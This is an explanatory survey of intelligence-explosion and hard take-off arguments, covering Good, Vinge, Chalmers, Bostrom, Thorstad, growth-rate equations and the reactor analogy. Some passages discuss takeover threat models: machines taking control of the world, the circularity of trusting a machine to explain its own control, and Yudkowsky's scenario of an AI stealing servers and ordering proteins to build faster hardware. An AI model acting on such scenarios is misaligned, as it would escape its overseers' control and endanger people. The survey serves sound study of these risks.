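# Early arguments about a hard take-off, the case for approaching the singularity in small steps, and the scaling of AI since 2020

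## What "intelligence explosion" and "hard take-off" mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one, so that their ability soon far exceeds the human level. A hard take-off is a rise from about human-level ability to far beyond it within minutes to months. Both ideas come from a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who, between the late 1940s and the 2010s, wrote about what would happen once a machine could do the work of the people who had built it. Several of them thought that humans might lose control of the outcome, and they disagreed about whether to approach such a machine in careful steps or as fast as possible. Their questions have become practical since 2020, as developers have quickly scaled up AI systems and used them for AI research.

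### The process and its product

Most of the arguments start from a machine at roughly the human level. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. A chess program does not meet this definition, however well it plays. An AGI does not have to think the way a person does.

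This literature defines "intelligence" only loosely. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, uses the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. MIRI concedes that this is a bit vague. The vagueness matters because much of the later dispute is about rates of growth, and without an agreed unit a phrase like "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning.

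Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI improves the system or research process that produces AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. A program that gets better at chess by playing against itself does not meet this definition, because it does not thereby get better at designing chess programs. Accounts differ on what does the improving. MIRI describes a single machine that surpasses humans at designing AI and then works on itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, describes AI that can substitute for human research labour and drive decades of scientific and technological progress within years or months. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a proposal by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, in which a community of AGIs improves rapidly by trading with one another.

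Definitions also differ in how capable the AI must become. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. The statistician I. J. Good, who had coined the phrase, required only that his "ultraintelligent machine" surpass any individual person, however clever. A machine could easily meet Good's definition and still achieve less than several thousand scientists working together.

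A seed AI is an early AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code until it is far more capable. It can start below human level, which appeals to small teams because they only have to build a modest program that then improves itself. MIRI's historical example is Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which improved itself within a limited domain but could not reach general intelligence.

The product of this process is usually called superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. MIRI adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts wisdom and skill in dealing with people among these fields, as well as creativity in science. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge divided the idea into two quite different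 kinds. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs much faster than ours. At a million times human speed, it would have about eleven and a half days of thought for every second of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, which Vinge found hard to describe except by analogy. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

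Sotala and Yampolskiy draw a related distinction between three ways machines might gain power quickly. In a *speed explosion*, machines design faster hardware and run on it, so they can design the next generation faster. A *hardware overhang* exists when computing power has outpaced software, so that whoever first writes the software for AGI can run thousands or millions of copies at once. They thought computers might already be close to this point. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10^16, although they warned that nobody can convert reliably between the two measures. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for improvements in software, where each AGI works out how to make a qualitatively smarter one. The three could happen together and reinforce one another.

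Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, coined the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans however capable it becomes. Some writers apply the term only to Yudkowsky's own designs, so Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer "safe AGI" as the general term.

### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's

"Singularity" is the most popular term in the subject, and its meaning varies the most. Vinge used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arises and humans can no longer predict what follows, a point "where our models must be discarded". A singularity in this sense requires superhuman intelligence, but not necessarily AI. Vinge also considered a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) kept Vinge's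 emphasis on the limits of foresight and wrote of "a core of unknowability" at the centre of the event. He suggested that humans might understand its problems no better than a dog understands the NASDAQ stock exchange.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous in a different sense. He uses it for the steep part of a long, smooth acceleration in technology that began far before the computer. He expects this acceleration to end with humans merging with their machines. MIRI gives his dates as 2030 for machines of human-level intelligence and 2045 for "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". That fifteen-year gap is long compared with the timescale Vinge considered. Vinge wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what might come "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

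In mathematics, a quantity that grows as 1/(T − t) has a singularity at time T, because it increases without limit as t approaches T and the formula is undefined at T itself. This is closer to Vinge's image of a model that stops working. A quantity that grows exponentially, as e^(kt), is finite at every moment and has no special point on its curve. Kurzweil's curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense either. Other writers, including Muehlhauser and Salamon, use "technological singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion.

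### Where authors draw the line between hard and soft

In a soft take-off, AI goes from about the human level to far beyond it, as in a hard take-off, but over years or decades, which leaves time to observe and respond. The AI developers Bugaj and Goertzel described both scenarios in their 2007 paper *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, along with a third, *capped intelligence*, in which something prevents every AGI from rising above a fixed level roughly comparable to the human one.

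Authors disagree about how fast a take-off must be to count as hard. Bugaj and Goertzel meant one that takes months or less, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, who themselves extend the term to "a few years or less", arguing that even a few years might be too little time for society to react properly. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, an entry by members of an online forum where much of this discussion took place, gives the range as "minutes, days, or months". A two-year rise is therefore hard by Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition and soft by the other two.

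Some definitions include more than time. For Sotala and Yampolskiy, an AGI in a hard take-off takes "effective control of the world". If a machine surpassed human ability in a month but kept doing what its owners asked, that would be a hard take-off under the wiki's definition, but it is unclear whether it would be one under Sotala and Yampolskiy's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik distinguishes take-offs by breadth. In his soft take-off, many sectors of society change together in response to small advances, while in his harder one a single project "goes foom", the slang in these debates for a sudden runaway. Breadth and speed are often related, but a whole economy could in principle advance rapidly within months, and a single project could pull away from its rivals over twenty years.

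A take-off can also change speed partway through. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine ten quiet years after the first AGI, long enough for people to feel safe, and then a hardware breakthrough that turns the soft take-off into a hard one.

### Date, speed and jump

Discussions of the future of AI often fail to distinguish between when human-level AI will arrive, how fast AI will improve afterward, and whether progress will jump. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* uses "AI timeline" for the first, meaning an expectation about how much time will pass before an event such as human-level AI.

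How hard a take-off is depends on how quickly a system passes the human level, whatever the date. Suppose that systems A and B both reach the human level in 2040, but A stays near it for twenty years and B passes it in a week. A forecast of 2040 would be right in both cases and would not distinguish them. Governments and engineers would have two decades to study A near the human level, but only a week to study B. If a system instead reached the human level in 2140 and passed it in a week, its take-off would be as hard as B's.

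Let H be the human level and S some level far above it, and let t(H) and t(S) be the times when the best system first reaches each. The date is t(H). The speed depends on the interval t(S) − t(H), which is at least twenty years for A and about a week for B.

A jump is a break in the curve, a single step that brings as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. Progress can be fast without one. If B's ability doubled every day, it would be 128 times as great after a week, but someone who measured it every hour would see a steady rise of about 3 per cent each time. A jump can also occur without fast progress after the human level. A's developers might have had only a clumsy assistant in 2039, then found one change of method that took them to the human level overnight, after which the system stayed there for twenty years. People who call progress "continuous" mean that it has no jumps,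 but many readers wrongly take them to mean that it will be slow.

The literature sometimes mixes forecasts of an intelligence explosion with forecasts of human-level AI. On when an intelligence explosion will happen, MIRI lists Yudkowsky's expectation that it will come by 2060 and the philosopher David Chalmers's credence of over one half that it will come by 2100. The same list includes a median of 2085 from a 2005 survey and a median of 2050 from a 2011 Oxford conference, but both are dates for human-level machines and apply to an explosion only if it follows at once.

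Good made separate predictions about when machine intelligence would arrive and how quickly the transition would happen. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1988. He also expected "a very short transition period" between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. No such brain had been built by 1988, which suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of the task but doesn't test his guess about the transition.

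### From von Neumann to Bostrom

Fears that machines would displace humanity are older than the computer. The novelist Samuel Butler called for the destruction of all machines in 1863. The more specific idea that machines might produce better machines has a precursor in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. Luke Muehlhauser's history of the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (posted as lukeprog, 2012), quotes lectures that von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949 about automata, abstract machines that build other machines. He said that an automaton below a certain critical size can produce only simpler ones. Above that size the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others that are more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself". He was discussing complexity, and made no claim in the passage about machines that outthink people.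 The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam later recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress that kept accelerating.

In a 1951 essay, Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". According to lukeprog's description of the essay, Turing thought machines would reach that point by learning and so improving their capabilities. In a radio talk the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even so the species would feel "greatly humbled".

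Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war. His IBM lecture, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), describes the full loop on its last page: people have a good enough machine design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The full phrase "intelligence explosion" appeared in 1965 in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the whole concept because of that paper. Vinge gave the idea its popular name and a wider audience with the essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

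The Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, opened in 1991. According to lukeprog, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later published began there. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, so there is little public record of those years. Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, discussed the same questions among people who already accepted the premises. Its name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about the future is. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, because he believed Friendly AI was the best technological challenge to confront first.

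Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about the speed of take-off on a shared blog in 2008, and later collected the exchange as a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the subject from mailing lists and blogs to general readers.

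## The argument that self-improvement would run away

Good's case for an intelligence explosion takes up only three sentences of his 1965 paper, and most later versions try to repair it or refute it. The passage, which readers can find in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, comes to the following argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
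2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the process repeats.
5. An intelligence explosion follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

In that passage, Good went straight from "even better machines" to the explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow, without spelling out the repetition. But in the paper's abstract, he wrote that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

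Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article in Gizmodo, writers who quote the passage almost always leave out this proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso affects whether people could safely hand over the work of invention, but not whether an explosion happens, since a disobedient machine could design its successor just as well as a docile one. It is also circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so would have to trust its advice before they had any means of control. Every successor would have to be docile too, and Good admitted that he could not guess what principles the later machines would devise.

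Designing a machine is intellectual work, but making a new chip also takes a factory, and developing a new AI takes experiments and a training run. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a three-month experiment to finish. Large teams design computers, and Good's definition only requires the machine to outperform each member individually. People might therefore have to run many copies of it to outperform the team.

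Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a fuller argument than Good did for why the improvement would repeat. If a machine is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Humans designed the first such machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. This shows only that each machine can improve on the last, and the gains could shrink so quickly that intelligence never rises far. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore reject Good's "unquestionably". They point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits further improvement.

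### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

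1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He calls these figures conservative and thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. With the stated figures, though, his conclusion would still be true if the rise from AI to AI++ took several decades, so the argument does not establish a hard take-off. In this paper, his credence in human-level AI by 2100 is over one half, but MIRI lists that figure as a forecast of the intelligence explosion.

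Every line also includes the words "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this phrase excuses anything that might get in the way, and that Chalmers would not define his levels of AI. The published paper largely addresses both complaints. It defines the levels, at least for readers who accept some measure of intelligence, and it limits "defeater" to something that prevents intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater. If human-level machines lacked the ability to design better ones, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be unsound. Chalmers concedes that the line can blur, for example when a shortage of resources stops the work.

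Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be a choice by people or machines not to pursue it. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that it was not in their interest. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, most of them thought the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create successors could start the process, but Chalmers notes that if other AI+ systems already existed, they might keep it in check.

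#### The step to human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments that AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Some philosophers deny that a computer can do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose appeal to Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, and Hubert Dreyfus holds that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer, and that engineers could use whatever physical process the brain uses. John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect simulation might still lack a mind. Their objection does not affect this argument,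 because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone. A machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that the mind is partly non-physical, in a way engineers cannot reproduce. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

#### The step to more than human

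The case for AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible in any obvious way. Brain simulation has the same limitation, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, and that fast simulated brains would at least help people find an extendible method.

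Machine learning has turned out to be extendible over a wide range. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the language model GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. This is good evidence about the range below the human level but weaker evidence about what happens at that level. An opponent could still argue that humans are near a peak in intelligence that is hard to get beyond. Chalmers finds it implausible that the human ability to create intelligence would run out at exactly the human level, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit.

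#### The step to superintelligence

Chalmers uses mathematical induction for the last step. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. If each AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is ahead of it by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. The argument works only if δ is a ratio. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, for example, AI₄₉ is the first to be more than a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀. The pattern only has to continue until the sequence reaches AI++.

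The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design other intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural threat to this thesis. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence produces only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. No machine in the series gets anywhere near superintelligence, even though each surpasses its designer, as Good's argument requires.

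The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured, since for almost any measure on which it is true, someone could choose another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it is false. Chalmers replies that the measure has to match the ordinary sense of "intelligence" well enough for "far beyond human" to keep its meaning. He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. Suppose a system can use some capacity G, such as programming ability, to create systems with more of G. If a second capacity H, such as scientific reasoning, rises whenever G rises far enough, then both will explode. But G could explode without H if, for example, machines became extraordinarily good at programming and remained poor at diplomacy. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations an open question.

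The induction alone doesn't establish how fast AI would improve, since each generation could take a century. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### The returns condition

Chalmers quotes a simple argument about speed that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later abandoned. The argument starts from the premise that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. This assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of thought. If each requires more than the last, the total time may be infinite, depending on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the speed.

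Economists have an equation for this, which goes back to Charles Jones's work on innovation in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI software. Let S be software ability, in the sense of how much research work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × E^λ

where the growth rate is the percentage increase per unit of time and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra effort yields. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is usually less than two because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the same effort yields progress only 1/2^β times as fast.

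Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Twice the software ability means twice the research effort, so E is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get shorter if λ is greater than β and longer if it is smaller. The condition for shorter doublings often appears as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

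Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ is 0.8, β values of about 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 give factors of roughly 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

| Factor | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.9 months | 15 days | 39 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 34 months | over 10 years | 43 years |

If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the doubling times are 12 months, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. S would have grown a millionfold by about one day before the end of that period, and at 40 months the equation gives no finite value, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. A factor of 1.0 gives exponential growth, and at 1.3 progress never stops but keeps getting slower.

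Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, because β is above zero in each. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which identical AI researchers each write one paper a month, and enough papers double the number of researchers the hardware can run. Starting with one researcher, if the first three doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, each is still harder than the last, but they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take 8 months. The process accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

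The returns condition determines whether progress speeds up, but not how hard the take-off is. Forethought gives a case in which the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer. Progress is slowing, yet software ability still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If each doubling instead took 0.7 times as long as the one before, but the first took fifty years, software ability would take 167 years to diverge. A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treats the speed of progress on the day AI takes over the research as a separate parameter from the returns.

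Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question. Epoch AI's estimates put λ above β for some kinds of software and below it for others, with wide margins of error. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI currently contributes too little to its own development to sustain an acceleration, although its contribution seems to be growing.

The equation also counts thought as the only input to research, although AI researchers use much of their computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces E with a function of two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute, and the result depends on how well one can substitute for the other. If they substitute poorly and the stock of computers is fixed, effective effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Near that ceiling, λ no longer helps and the growth rate falls as S^(−β),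 so progress fizzles for any β above zero.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement in capability speeds up research. If each new generation needs a three-month training run, twenty generations take at least five years, no matter how fast the machines think. Forethought replies to both points that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the runs could keep getting shorter. That is plausible for a while, although developers have generally used such savings to train larger systems rather than to finish sooner.

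### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained attack on the growth assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level, so the arrival of human-level AI would not refute him. He denies that there is good evidence that growth would then keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because he thinks such growth is very improbable before considering the evidence, he asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

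Thorstad starts with diminishing returns, comparing research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because of enormous increases in labour and capital, as the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researchers.

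The chip figures support Thorstad's case less than they seem to. Research effort had to rise eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, to keep up a steady pace while productivity fell eighteenfold. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, which corresponds to an r of about 5 in the equation above, far over the threshold. The figures show that a steep fall in research productivity can go together with returns high enough for an explosion. They are not a forecast for AI, because chips did not do the research in those years and software may behave differently. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad would need evidence that difficulty rises faster than ability, and most of his examples show only that difficulty rises.

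In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a summary by Harris, one commenter objected to Thorstad's paper on the grounds that standard economic models predict ever-faster growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that output can pay for more AI. A defender replied that the paper never treats diminishing returns as decisive. They are one of five reasons for doubt, and the burden of overcoming them falls on those who predict the explosion. This describes the paper fairly, but it leaves open how improbable an explosion was to begin with, and the two sides had no common ground on that question. The defender also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy that grew steadily at ten times today's rate would be astonishing but would still fall short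 of the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks.

Bottlenecks may be his stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining, power generation and building chip factories could each be part of the slow tenth. A critic in the same discussion answered that intelligent search finds ways round bottlenecks, and asked why they had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. Another commenter noted that a developer who is short of data can use more computing power to generate it, or look for algorithms that need less. These replies work well against the idea that one missing input must stop progress. They are weaker against the idea that bottlenecks would keep slowing it, because the substitutes can run short too, and progress in chess programs did not depend on building power stations.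 Cunningham and colleagues add an economic route, in which more capable AI brings in more money to buy chips, but chips take time to make.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities that have grown so quickly. The number of transistors on the best chips went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. As Chalmers warned, this partly reflects the scales used to measure the gains. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred. A linear rise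 in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. The toy model with the papers also partly avoids the objection, because its AIs don't become more intelligent and the hardware just runs more of them. But if the extra researchers are never better than the first, it is unclear how far beyond human ability their work could take a single machine.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he argues that there is very little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses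 intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and did not design computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability was small, or that the machines Turing designed could themselves design anything. Chalmers offers other considerations, such as that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of a limit, but these suggest that there is room for improvement above the human level without showing that machines could make that improvement quickly.

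Thorstad treats Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* similarly. Bostrom says the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals its "optimization power", the design effort that goes into it, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If the system supplies its own design effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. On his figures, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He defends this supposition by saying it would fit a system whose capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as computers' capacity roughly has. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant and that capacity is not intelligence.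 The first objection matters less than he suggests, because the eighteenfold rise in effort is small compared with the growth in capacity over the same period. The second is serious, because the historical record doesn't support Bostrom's curve without some link between hardware and intelligence.

### Why the equation's infinity is not a forecast

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The fit was reasonable for its time. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew at an increasing rate. Growth then slowed, and the projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Von Foerster and his colleagues were wrong only in assuming that the conditions behind the acceleration would last.

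The case with the factor of 0.7 likewise reaches infinity at 40 months only if λ and β stay constant however large S becomes, and nobody has a reason to think that they do. Chalmers grants that finite energy and the laws of physics rule out endless doubling, and Forethought expects returns to fall as software approaches physical limits. Some limits may be quite low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving it can bring at most another factor of two. They expect AI to help with some parts of its own development much more than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall once the parts it helps less make up most of the cost.

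A spurt could still be large enough that the people living through it would care little whether it was a true explosion or one that runs out. Suppose the doubling times shrink by the factor of 0.7 for five doublings, so that S is 32 times its starting value after 33 months. Returns then worsen, and each later doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before. S never diverges, and its growth is a fizzle from the fifth doubling on, but it passes a thousand times its starting value after about five and a half years, almost twice as fast as steady exponential growth from the same start.

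Even a very large S would not mean unlimited ability, because S measures only how much AI research a machine can do with a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. This is Chalmers's problem of correlation again. A machine a million times more efficient at improving software might be no better at running a clinical trial, because patients would still take as long to recover.

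## Whether the rise would be sudden or gradual

Even if progress keeps speeding up, machines could take a week or decades to go from the human level to far beyond it. Much depends on how soon a machine can use each improvement to make the next, and on whether the project that made the improvement can keep it to itself. Writers who expected a hard take-off thought that a machine would reuse its improvements almost at once and that one project could keep them to itself. Their critics expected improvements to arise in many places and spread.

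### Why machines might improve faster than people have

Software has several advantages over human researchers that do not depend on better ideas. A program that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours. Each human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but a finished program, including everything it has learned, can be copied to another computer in the time it takes to transfer the file. If there were a hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power than one program needs, many copies could start work the same day. Unlike a person with a brain, a program could also read its own code, change a copy, test it and keep whatever works.

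The advantages of number and speed multiply, so a hundred copies of an AI running at ten times human speed supply as many hours of thought as a thousand people. They would finish a project a thousand times sooner than one person only if the work could be split into independent parts and was never delayed by an experiment.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that past growth is a poor guide to what a self-improving AI could do. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but people could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuits. An AI could use its gains to make the equivalent of all three improvements to itself. Yudkowsky calls the gains from such improvements "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compares them to the chain reaction in the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built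 in Chicago in 1942.

In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Yudkowsky calls the AI equivalent of a k below one an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that w units of thinking improve a machine by only the natural logarithm of w, because the easy discoveries soon run out. If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but if k is well above one and the gains come back quickly, there is a hard take-off.

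The speed of a rise depends as much on how long each gain takes to produce the next as on the size of the gain. In Fermi's reactor k, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

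For an AI, the delay is the time between finding an improvement and using it. New chip factories take years to build, but rewriting software or renting (or stealing) servers may take very little time. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI makes these quick gains first. By the time they run out, it is intelligent enough to design proteins. It orders them from laboratories that deliver within three days, then uses them to build molecular machinery that makes faster processors. The scenario works only if each stage improves the AI enough to reach the next. The reactor example does not show that this would happen, and Yudkowsky says he does not intend it as an argument by analogy.

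Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence cost exponentially more design effort than the last, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not need even ten times as long. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says that a more careful one leads to roughly the same conclusion. In a later exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he adds that natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" that humans have, yet only humans build nuclear plants. He infers that a fairly small change in design must have made humans capable in a great many fields at once.

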